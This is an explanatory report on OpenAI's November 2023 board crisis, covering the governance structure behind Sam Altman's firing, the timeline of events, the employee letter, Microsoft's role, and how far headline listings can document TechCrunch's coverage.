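# TechCrunch's coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

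## OpenAI's board, TechCrunch and the surviving record

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim CEO and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, soon announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday more than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman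 to return as chief executive under a mostly new board. TechCrunch, an American news site about technology and startups, covered the story as it unfolded, as did most of the technology press.

### Control without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's directors stayed in charge. OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

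The directors' control came from OpenAI's structure as a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners supply money but stay out of management. OpenAI's paperwork named the nonprofit as the general partner and investors and employees as the limited partners. The limited partners all signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The Charter states OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to outperform people at most paid work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

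Microsoft invested its first $1 billion later in 2019. By November 2023 its investment had reached $13 billion and it still had no seat on the board, according to *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023), which Fortune published on the fourth day of the crisis. The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Tiger Global had no say either. OpenAI's investors could not elect or remove directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can, and the directors had no legal duty to earn them a return. Karen Brenner, who runs law and business programmes at New York University's business school, told Confino that the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally".

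Investors had no vote on the board's decisions, but they could put pressure on the directors. They could complain in public or in private, or withhold future money where their contracts allowed it, and Microsoft could in principle cut off the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on. An investor who wanted Altman back had to persuade the directors or make it too difficult for them to hold out. Microsoft therefore had some power even though it could not overrule the board. Brenner made much the same point to Confino, saying that investors had little say in the formal governance but considerable influence because they supplied the capital.

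### Four votes out of six

In March 2019 OpenAI listed eight directors. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The other five came from outside it, including Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* traces the later changes through tax filings and public announcements. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joined in May 2021, and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined that September. Holden Karnofsky resigned that autumn, citing a possible conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. That left nine directors, six of them from outside the company.

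The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and Hurd, all outsiders, left the board in 2023 before the crisis, and OpenAI did not fill their seats. That left three insiders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three outsiders, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

The size of the board mattered because of its voting rule. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that bylaws dating from January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members. A majority could also act in writing, without a formal meeting or warning to the director concerned. Four directors who wanted Altman gone could therefore remove him on a board of six, but on a board of nine they would have been one vote short.

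Four votes were the smallest possible majority on the six-member board, which made Sutskever's vote decisive. On their own, the three outside directors could only have tied with the three insiders. Sutskever joined them, and the four removed Altman as chief executive and took both him and Brockman off the board. Brockman, then chairman, later wrote that he had not known the meeting would happen.

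The earlier departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd lowered the number of votes needed from five to four and left no other outside directors to persuade or to object. Accounts of the crisis sometimes treat these departures as its cause, but the change in the vote count doesn't establish that. Nobody has established how the three would have voted, and any one of them might have supplied the fifth vote on a larger board.

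The same rule then protected the four remaining directors. OpenAI's statement of 17 November named Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the whole of the board, and from then on only they could appoint new directors or remove one another. No shareholders' meeting could replace them. The employee letter therefore demanded that the directors resign, since the staff could not ask any other body to vote them out. Altman also could not return as OpenAI's chief executive without the consent of the people who had just fired him.

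In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must legally consider its mission and other interests as well as those of its shareholders. It also replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the change took effect, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo is still on the board.

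### TechCrunch in 2023

Michael Arrington and Keith Teare founded TechCrunch in June 2005, and it became known for covering young companies that larger publications ignored. Axios' *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent* (2025) ranks it among the most influential technology news sites in Silicon Valley, read by investors and startup founders. From 2007 to 2015 it also ran Crunchbase, a database of who had invested in which startup. TechCrunch's intended readers were likely to want to know what a boardroom fight would mean for companies building on OpenAI's software, or for the funds that had backed it.

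The internet company AOL bought TechCrunch in 2010, and the telephone company Verizon acquired AOL in 2015. In 2021 Verizon sold its media businesses to the private equity firm Apollo, which ran them under the name Yahoo and still owned TechCrunch during the November 2023 crisis. In March 2025 Yahoo sold the site for an undisclosed price to Regent, an investment firm that was collecting technology publications. TechCrunch's editor in chief, Connie Loizos, said Yahoo kept a small stake, according to a Variety report cited in *Yahoo sells TechCrunch for undisclosed amount* (Roush, 2025).

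In Lux Capital's *TechCrunch+ Termination*, an essay from early 2024, a former managing editor of TechCrunch described advertising and events as the two halves of its business. Its main conference, Disrupt, drew around 10,000 people a year. Founders of young companies could buy cheap passes, and executives from older technology companies paid much more to be near them. Large cloud providers also paid well to reach founders through advertising, because a founder who chooses a provider early may stay with it for years. A thousand page views on TechCrunch could be worth five to ten times as much as a thousand on a general site such as HuffPost. TechCrunch also had a paid subscription service, TechCrunch+, which was still running during the OpenAI crisis and closed a few months later.

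According to the same essay, stories about big names paid for the startup reporting. At times more than 90% of the site's traffic came from Google Search and Google News, and most of those readers were looking for big names. A short article on something Elon Musk had said could take about 15 minutes to write and bring in 100,000 page views or more. Sam Altman's firing was also heavily searched, so TechCrunch, like its competitors, had ordinary commercial reasons to publish on it early and often. Those reasons are not evidence of how carefully its reporters worked that week.

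Discussions of TechCrunch's independence often bring up a dispute from 2011, when Arrington, then co-editor, became head of CrunchFund, a $20 million venture capital fund that might invest in companies the site wrote about. Critics objected to the conflict of interest. After two weeks of public argument, AOL confirmed that he no longer worked there, as the Los Angeles Times' *AOL and TechCrunch founder Michael Arrington part ways* (2011) reported, and his co-editor, Erick Schonfeld, took over. AOL's own position was awkward because it remained a partner in the fund. The dispute is not evidence of bias in TechCrunch's coverage of OpenAI, since by November 2023 Arrington had been gone for twelve years and the site had changed owners twice more.

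### What a headline listing can establish

This account of TechCrunch's coverage draws on dated headline listings and other outlets' reports of the same events, not on TechCrunch's own articles. The evidence about the crisis itself is fuller because OpenAI published statements, many news organisations covered it, and several of the people involved have since described it, some under oath. The limits below therefore apply much more to claims about the coverage than to claims about the firing.

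A headline listing is a page that shows which outlets had published on a story by a given time. The most useful ones for technology news come from Techmeme, which has gathered and ranked links to stories on a single page since 2005 and keeps dated snapshots of that page. Every visitor sees the same version. Links to other outlets' articles on the same subject usually appear under a leading story.

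If a snapshot from five in the afternoon includes a link to a TechCrunch article, the article must have existed by then. The snapshot also preserves a headline and sometimes the reporter's name. These details are useful when a story moves fast. If a headline describes Altman as on his way back when the board had just chosen somebody else, a reader can see the mismatch without the article.

However, a snapshot's time shows only the latest an article could have been published. The article might have gone up at one minute to five or at one o'clock. If two outlets appear in the same snapshot, a reader can't tell which published first, even from their order on the page. Techmeme's founder, Rivera (2025), explains in his anniversary essay, *Explaining, at some length, Techmeme's 20 years of consistency*, that the site's software and editors rank links by which report they judge best. A thorough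 article published later can therefore appear above the scoop that prompted it.

Until 2013 every headline on Techmeme was quoted from the publisher. That year Techmeme announced that its editors would begin writing some of them, because publishers' headlines were often too vague for readers who wanted to scan the news in five minutes or less. The publisher's own headline would still follow the new one on top stories that carried an excerpt. The change makes a listing more informative for its usual readers but less reliable as a record of what an outlet printed. The editors also reserved the right to use a headline to "challenge, correct, refute, or even undermine" the article it linked to. A pointed headline above a TechCrunch link could therefore be Techmeme's view of the news, and a historian could wrongly attribute it to TechCrunch.

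Absence from a listing is even weaker evidence. Techmeme's editors may have left an article out because they thought another outlet had covered the point better. Techmeme's software also has to read the full text of an article to sort it, and Rivera complained in 2025 that many sites were blocking nearly all automated readers to stop companies gathering text to train language models. Publishers sometimes drop off Techmeme this way without meaning to. It is unclear how far the problem had spread by November 2023, but it is reason enough not to conclude that TechCrunch had nothing on a development because a snapshot has no TechCrunch link.

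A listing also does not show what an article argued or how it changed after publication. Two reporters can write under nearly the same headline, but one may present the firing as a dispute about safety and the other as a failure of governance, depending on whom they quote and how much they hedge. News sites also routinely add to a developing story at the same web address, sometimes without a note, so the current text may differ from what readers saw on the night of 17 November.

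## How the firing was reported, 17 to 19 November

OpenAI broke the news itself, in a post on its website at about 12:30 p.m. on Friday in San Francisco (3:30 p.m. in New York, according to CNN). OpenAI wrote that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It added that this had made the directors' job harder and that they no longer had confidence in him. The post included no example of anything Altman had misstated or withheld. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, that the company declined to answer questions about it.

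Much of the post was about Murati. She had spent five years on OpenAI's leadership team and already ran research, product and safety. The directors expected a "seamless transition" while they looked for a permanent chief executive. Brockman would lose the chairmanship, but they expected him to keep his job and report to the new chief executive.

### Brockman's two posts

Brockman resigned that same day and broke the news himself by publishing on X the message he had sent to employees, which included the words "based on today's news, i quit". Bloomberg's report on the resignation, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023), is timestamped 5:22 p.m. San Francisco time.

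Later that evening Brockman posted a longer account, which Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) printed in full. On Thursday night Sutskever had texted Altman asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call with the whole board except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. Sutskever texted Brockman at 12:19 p.m. and sent him a link to a second call at 12:23. On that call Brockman learned that he was being removed from the board and that Altman had been fired. OpenAI published its announcement at around the same time. Brockman believed that the rest of the management team found out shortly afterwards, except for Murati, who had known since the night before.

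The times in Brockman's account are consistent with CNN's, and he was describing his own call. He was not on Altman's call, but Altman reposted the account, so Altman evidently did not object to it. The account is good evidence of how the directors carried out the firing, but it contains nothing about their reasons. Brockman wrote that he and Altman were "still trying to figure out exactly what happened".

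The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported the next departures, citing unnamed sources. According to the site, three researchers had told associates they had resigned. They were Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI, and Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years. The blog roundup *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) includes that passage and dated excerpts from many other reports from that week.

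The Information also obtained a transcript of a staff meeting held on Friday afternoon. At least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". He said it did not, and that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Kevin Roose of The New York Times had a similar account from a person briefed on the remarks. A transcript is stronger evidence than a briefed source's account, but readers saw only the parts The Information chose to publish.

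### TechCrunch's first headline

TechCrunch reported the firing in a story by Kyle Wiggers headlined "Sam Altman ousted as OpenAI's CEO". The headline listing doesn't include a publication time, but the story probably appeared after about 12:30 p.m. in San Francisco. A person familiar with the situation told Axios that Microsoft learned of the firing only a minute before the public, so a reporter is unlikely to have had the story much before OpenAI's own post. Without a timestamped snapshot of the listing, it isn't possible to tell whether TechCrunch was fast or slow.

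TechCrunch's headline used "ousted", which is accurate and blunter than OpenAI's own wording, which called the event a "leadership transition" and said Altman would "depart". The headline gives no reason for the firing, though Wiggers may have quoted the board's accusation in his first line. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023), Fortune's first-day story, included the board's phrase "not consistently candid" in its full headline. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) put an interpretation before the news.

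Fortune and SiliconANGLE also expanded their first-day stories after publishing them. Robison's story for Fortune is stamped 3:40 p.m. in New York, about ten minutes after the announcement, yet it includes Brockman's resignation "hours later". Fortune had added to the story without changing the time. SiliconANGLE was more open about its changes and listed them in a note at the top, including new statements, departures and possible reasons.

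Wiggers's headline shows only that the site covered the firing. Any TechCrunch coverage of Brockman's resignation, the weekend talks or Shear's appointment would need separate entries.

### The talks on Altman's return

From Saturday, most of the news came from anonymous sources. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), a running account in Fortune, credits each development to the outlet that reported it. The New York Times, citing three anonymous sources, reported that Altman and Brockman were pitching a new AI company to investors. Forbes, also citing anonymous sources, reported that investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening to sue and to withhold computing power. The Verge reported that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and bring Altman back, but had then wavered and missed a 5 p.m. Saturday deadline, after which many employees were prepared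 to quit.

The Verge described its source as "close to Altman". Such a source could know a good deal about the negotiations but would also benefit if readers thought Altman's return was nearly settled. The report may have been right about what the directors had said on Saturday, but it was weak evidence of what they would do next. Some outside observers noticed the imbalance in the coverage at the time, including the newsletter writer Eric Newcomer, who remarked that anyone following the news would think Altman's return "a fait accompli".

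The only documentary evidence that Altman and Brockman might return was a memo that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to employees on Saturday night. Kwon wrote that the company was "optimistic" about getting them back, The Information reported. But as an executive, he had no vote on the matter.

On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's offices on a guest badge. Bloomberg reported that Murati and other executives were pressing the board to reinstate him and Brockman, and that a main sticking point was the executives' demand that the directors resign. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, was expected to join a new board, along with someone from Microsoft. CNN reported another 5 p.m. deadline that day for the board to accept Altman's demands. Either the parties set two deadlines on successive days or one of the accounts has the wrong day. The talks then stalled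 over who would sit on the board and what its role would be, people familiar with them told Bloomberg.

One Fortune (2023) article still includes both developments from Sunday 19 November. A photo caption reports that Murati planned to rehire Altman and Brockman, while the opening sentence reports that Sutskever told staff Shear would take over and Altman would not be coming back.

### Shear's appointment

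The Information reported Sutskever's announcement to staff on Sunday night, and The Verge reported Shear's appointment, citing a person familiar with the matter. It also noted that Murati, whom Shear was replacing, had publicly sided with Altman.

The New York Times then obtained a memo to staff, signed by all four directors, explaining the firing. The newspaper's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023) quotes them calling the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They wrote that Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, and that he had lost their trust. The directors tied their complaint to the board's supervisory role in slightly stronger terms than in Friday's post, but again cited no specific incident.

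Shear confirmed the appointment himself in a post whose archived copy is timed 9:01 a.m. UTC on Monday, or 1:01 a.m. in San Francisco (Shear, 2023). He had received the call that day and accepted after "just a few hours", as NDTV quoted him. He promised to hire an independent investigator to report on the events leading up to the firing.

Later chronologies can confuse the order of events. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* puts Microsoft's hiring of Altman and Brockman on 19 November and Shear's appointment on the 20th. But the board must have chosen Shear first, because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in his post announcing the job offer that he looked forward to getting to know Shear. The Axios dates make sense if the second refers to Shear's public confirmation rather than the board's decision.

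### Three explanations and the evidence for each

By Monday morning there were three main explanations for the firing. The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour. Several reporters' sources had described a dispute over safety and the speed of commercialisation. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication.

Only the directors knew first-hand why they had voted as they did, and both times they gave lack of candour as the reason. Newcomer, drawing on his sources, wrote that some directors sincerely found Altman dishonest and unreliable, and felt they could not oversee the company because they could not believe what he told them. This is evidence that the accusation was sincere, but it does not show that it was true.

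The first concrete examples to circulate were small. Business Insider reported, from people familiar with the matter, that Sutskever had passed on two explanations from the board: that Altman had given the same project to two people at OpenAI, and that he had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. Staff found these unconvincing. Both are relevant to a charge about candour, the second more than the first, but neither looks like sufficient grounds to fire a chief executive without warning. Fuller accounts came later, such as the one BNN Bloomberg (2023) published in December.

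More sources supported the second explanation, though much of what they offered was context. The Information reported that the firing "followed" internal arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, which gives the order of events but does not establish the cause. It also reported that some employees took their colleagues' questions about a coup to imply that Sutskever might have thought Altman was commercialising too quickly. That was an inference from the questions rather than Sutskever's own account of his reasons.

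Other reports were more direct. The technology journalist Kara Swisher wrote on Friday of a "misalignment" between people at OpenAI who favoured profit and those who favoured the nonprofit. Her sources put Sutskever at the centre of the firing and described tensions over his role and influence and over the pace of new products. They saw OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November as the moment when Altman had pushed too far. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialisation, safety and speed, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*. By Saturday, Fortune (2023) had called the strain between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its commercial power "one leading early theory".

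Lightcap's memo to staff on Saturday morning contradicted at least the safety part of this. He wrote that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or anything related to OpenAI's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Instead there had been "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) published the full text, and Reuters' *OpenAI CEO's ouster was over "breakdown of communications," not "malfeasance"* (2023) confirms that Reuters had also seen it.

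Two newsrooms had the memo, so Lightcap very likely wrote it, but that does not show he had direct knowledge of the board's decision. He told staff that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that management had since had several conversations with the board. His explanation therefore summarized what directors had told executives, which did not justify his use of the word "definitively". He was also trying to keep employees, customers and Microsoft calm.

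The first and third explanations may also describe the same events, since communication between a chief executive and his board has broken down if he misleads them. But the directors blamed Altman, whereas a breakdown "between" two parties could be the fault of either or both.

Shear's post was further evidence against the safety explanation. He wrote that he had checked the reasoning behind the firing before taking the job, and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He said their reasoning was "completely different", and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Like Lightcap, he was reporting what he had learned from the directors. NDTV wrote that Shear had denied that Altman was fired over safety concerns, but his wording was narrower. His denial counts against a quarrel over a particular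 product or model, but does not exclude a more general worry that the board could not trust what its chief executive told it about safety.

### The Q* letter

A fourth explanation appeared on 22 November, after OpenAI had announced the agreement for Altman's return. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Reuters, 2023) cited two unnamed people who said that several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing, warning of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery concerned a secret project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). By the next morning, Hetzner (2023) had written in Fortune that a potential breakthrough "may have contributed" to the firing.

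Reuters' sources claimed less than that summary suggests. They described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances, which also included concerns about commercialising advances before understanding the consequences. Reuters had not been able to review a copy. The Verge soon cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing.

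One version of the Reuters report said the researchers "wrote" a letter to the board, and another said they "sent" it. The difference matters because somebody could have written a letter that never reached the directors. In that case, The Verge's source and Reuters' sources could both be right about the letter, although Reuters' sources would be wrong about its effect on the decision. Two anonymous sources against one is a weak basis for choosing between the accounts. As the blogger Nick Heer pointed out at the time, the dispute was about whether the directors had received a letter claiming a breakthrough and whether it had influenced them, not whether OpenAI had really made one.

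## The employee letter, Microsoft and Altman's return

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on who ran the company, but it could veto some other decisions. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, investors had approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners and any merger or dissolution. Votes were weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found the memo among more than 200 documents from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The decisions GeekWire lists do not include firing the chief executive.

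Much of the evidence about Microsoft's conduct during the crisis comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping them. According to Dechert (2026), Microsoft's law firm, a jury in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026 and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed all his claims. The emails and text messages from the case are better evidence than anonymous briefings, though Musk's side selected the exhibits to support his claims.

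According to the documents, Murati called Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". Altman's call was at noon and OpenAI published its post at about 12:30, so the two men may have had around 40 minutes' notice of the announcement, rather than the one minute a source had described to Axios. The source was right that nobody had consulted Microsoft.

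Microsoft had practical leverage over OpenAI. Mollman (2023) pointed out that weekend, in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*, that Microsoft had not necessarily delivered all the money it had committed, and that OpenAI might not survive without its support. Mollman also relayed reports that Microsoft was among the investors working to reinstate Altman and replace the board. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports that Nadella denied at the 2026 trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft could have worked for Altman's return without Nadella demanding it.

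### The job at Microsoft

On Friday Nadella publicly reaffirmed Microsoft's commitment to "Mira and the team". At 7:42 on Saturday morning he texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he passed on a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith's staff had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday.

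Nadella announced on Sunday night that Altman and Brockman "will be joining Microsoft", along with colleagues, to run a new AI research team (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023). Microsoft's page dates the statement 19 November, while Techmeme lists TechCrunch's story on it, by Manish Singh, on 20 November. OPB's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023) puts Nadella's post just before 3 a.m. on Monday in New York, which was still Sunday on the West Coast, so the dates are compatible. The listing doesn't show whether Singh treated the move as settled.

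Some headlines treated Altman's move to Microsoft as complete. Fortune's first story was titled *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Robison, 2023), and OPB's headline used "joins", although its article began with "will join". By Monday evening, Fortune's *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) was warning that the move reportedly wasn't "a done deal". The Verge had reported that Altman and Brockman would still return to OpenAI if the directors who had removed them resigned. Nadella told interviewers that day that he could not say who would be OpenAI's chief executive on Tuesday morning.

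Altman later wrote that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening", so the plan was more than a gesture by Nadella. But Microsoft could not register the subsidiary until Monday, and by Tuesday night, before starting the job, Altman had agreed to return to OpenAI.

Nadella explained to the jury that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or going to Google or to Musk's company, xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion. At trial, he acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion, Atkins reports.

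### What the employees demanded

Employees sent the letter to the four directors on Monday. They wrote that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company", and that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They said executives had repeatedly asked for the facts behind the firing but had never received written evidence. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes these passages at length. The employees also objected to the board replacing Murati with Shear, and wrote that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

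In the letter's closing lines, which Money Central reprinted, the employees demanded that all the current directors resign, appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Hurd had left the board earlier that year.

The threat was a little less firm than the headlines. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, but also that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their terms. They added that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Tech Monitor and Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* both quoted that line.

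At that point Nadella had publicly promised jobs only to Altman, Brockman and unspecified "colleagues", and Jones noted that Microsoft had not commented on hiring everyone. Later evidence supports the employees. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Nadella testified he had offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who might leave. The $25 billion estimate would also make little sense if he had meant only a few dozen researchers.

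Sutskever, who had cast the fourth vote against Altman and given him the news, also signed the letter, calling for the resignation of a board that included himself. Shortly before the letter came out, he posted on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions". Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns* reproduces the quote from WIRED's report.

Sutskever's change of side did not reverse the decision, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four votes. Altman's supporters needed two of them to join Sutskever, since one would only have produced a tie. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, named D'Angelo as the most likely to change his mind, given the pressure he was probably under from his Silicon Valley peers. Sutskever's signature did weaken the directors' case, because the employees could now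 point out that someone who knew the reasons for the firing wanted to undo it.

Sutskever did not retract those reasons by signing the letter, however. He testified in 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. He also confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

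### From 490 signatures to 747

The number of signatories changed all day, and so did the total number of employees that reporters cited. The reports below are roughly in order of publication. WIRED's count comes from Slashdot's excerpt, and the second figure is from a post by Kara Swisher.

| Report | Signatures | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, in Slashdot | 490 | not given | – |
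| Swisher, in Tech Monitor | 505 | 700 | 72% |
| Fox Business | more than 500 | roughly 770 | about 65% |
| Jones, Monday evening | more than 700 | 770 | at least 91% |

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed the letter, according to people with direct knowledge cited in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Other accounts give 745, which also rounds to 97%.

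The number of signatures rose from 505 in Swisher's count to 747 in the last one because another 242 people signed. The staff total rose from 700 to 770 because reporters got a better figure, not because OpenAI hired 70 people that Monday. The earlier total was too low, since 747 signatures would be 107% of 700 employees. Swisher's 505 signatures were 72% of 700 employees but only 66% of 770. Measured against 770 throughout, the share who had signed rose by 31 percentage points to 97%, whereas starting from 72% gives a rise of only 25 points. The early percentage therefore overstated how widespread the revolt was at that point and understated its growth over the rest of the day.

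Twenty-three people had not signed by the end of the day. Some may have sided with the board, and others may have been on leave or asleep.

### Why people signed

Signing the letter committed an employee to very little. The directors seem to have noticed this. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the board was prepared to test whether staff would quit. The reported reasons for signing were, roughly, loyalty to Altman, money, fear that OpenAI would collapse and pressure from colleagues.

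Some employees backed Altman before the letter. Scott told colleagues in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign". Because the email was private, he was less likely to be exaggerating for the public, but he was presumably relying on what Altman's side had told him.

Employees had a concrete financial reason to want Altman back. They were in the middle of a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares from staff who otherwise can't easily sell them. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, and possibly others had offered to buy at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and no money had yet changed hands. Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

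One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that staff stood to lose shares and "millions and millions of dollars". DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* repeats the remark, along with a former employee's description of the threat as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Sohail wrote that most staff did not want to work for Microsoft, where they would have lost significant perks. Microsoft's estimate allowed for matching their pay and unvested shares, but it is unclear how much of that the signatories knew on Monday.

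An employee who thought OpenAI was about to collapse had a reason to sign the letter even if the board had been right about Altman, as Sutskever's testimony suggests. Customers were contacting the competing AI companies Anthropic and Cohere, and an investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and extended the offer to employees whose US visas might be at risk.

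Sohail reports that some employees felt pushed to sign the letter, and people familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that staff had pressured Sutskever all weekend. Shontell understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that after the firing the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Her account is secondhand, so it is better evidence of what the directors believed than of what Altman said.

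One person could have had all of these reasons at once. The employees who described a bluff or pressure were few and anonymous, and they spoke after Altman had returned, when nobody had to carry out the threat to resign. Given their accounts, the 747 signatures can't all be counted as votes of confidence in Altman, but the accounts don't show how many people signed mainly for money or out of fear.

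### The agreement of 21 to 22 November

On Monday night the three holdout directors still refused to resign. Investors were considering legal action, and one person at a venture fund said it could come the next day. Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer had "changed the calculus" for the directors by making the threat of a mass departure much more credible and giving Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

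Nadella wanted OpenAI to change how it ran itself. "Surprises are bad," he told Bloomberg on Monday, as Jones (2023) reported for Fortune. On Tuesday he, Scott and Smith texted with Altman about possible directors. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. At the trial, he testified that he had objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reported. He also said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

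GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto". Greene and Gordon did not join the board. But Smith also objected to Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, as "too risky". Summers got a seat anyway after Altman said he would accept him. Microsoft had a great deal of influence over the list but not the final say. The outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones, as Taylor told the jury.

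Late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco (Wednesday in New York), OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. The board would consist of Summers, D'Angelo and Taylor, who would be chairman. Under the terms Altman had described to Microsoft, Taylor would handle an investigation into the firing. Brockman also returned to the company.

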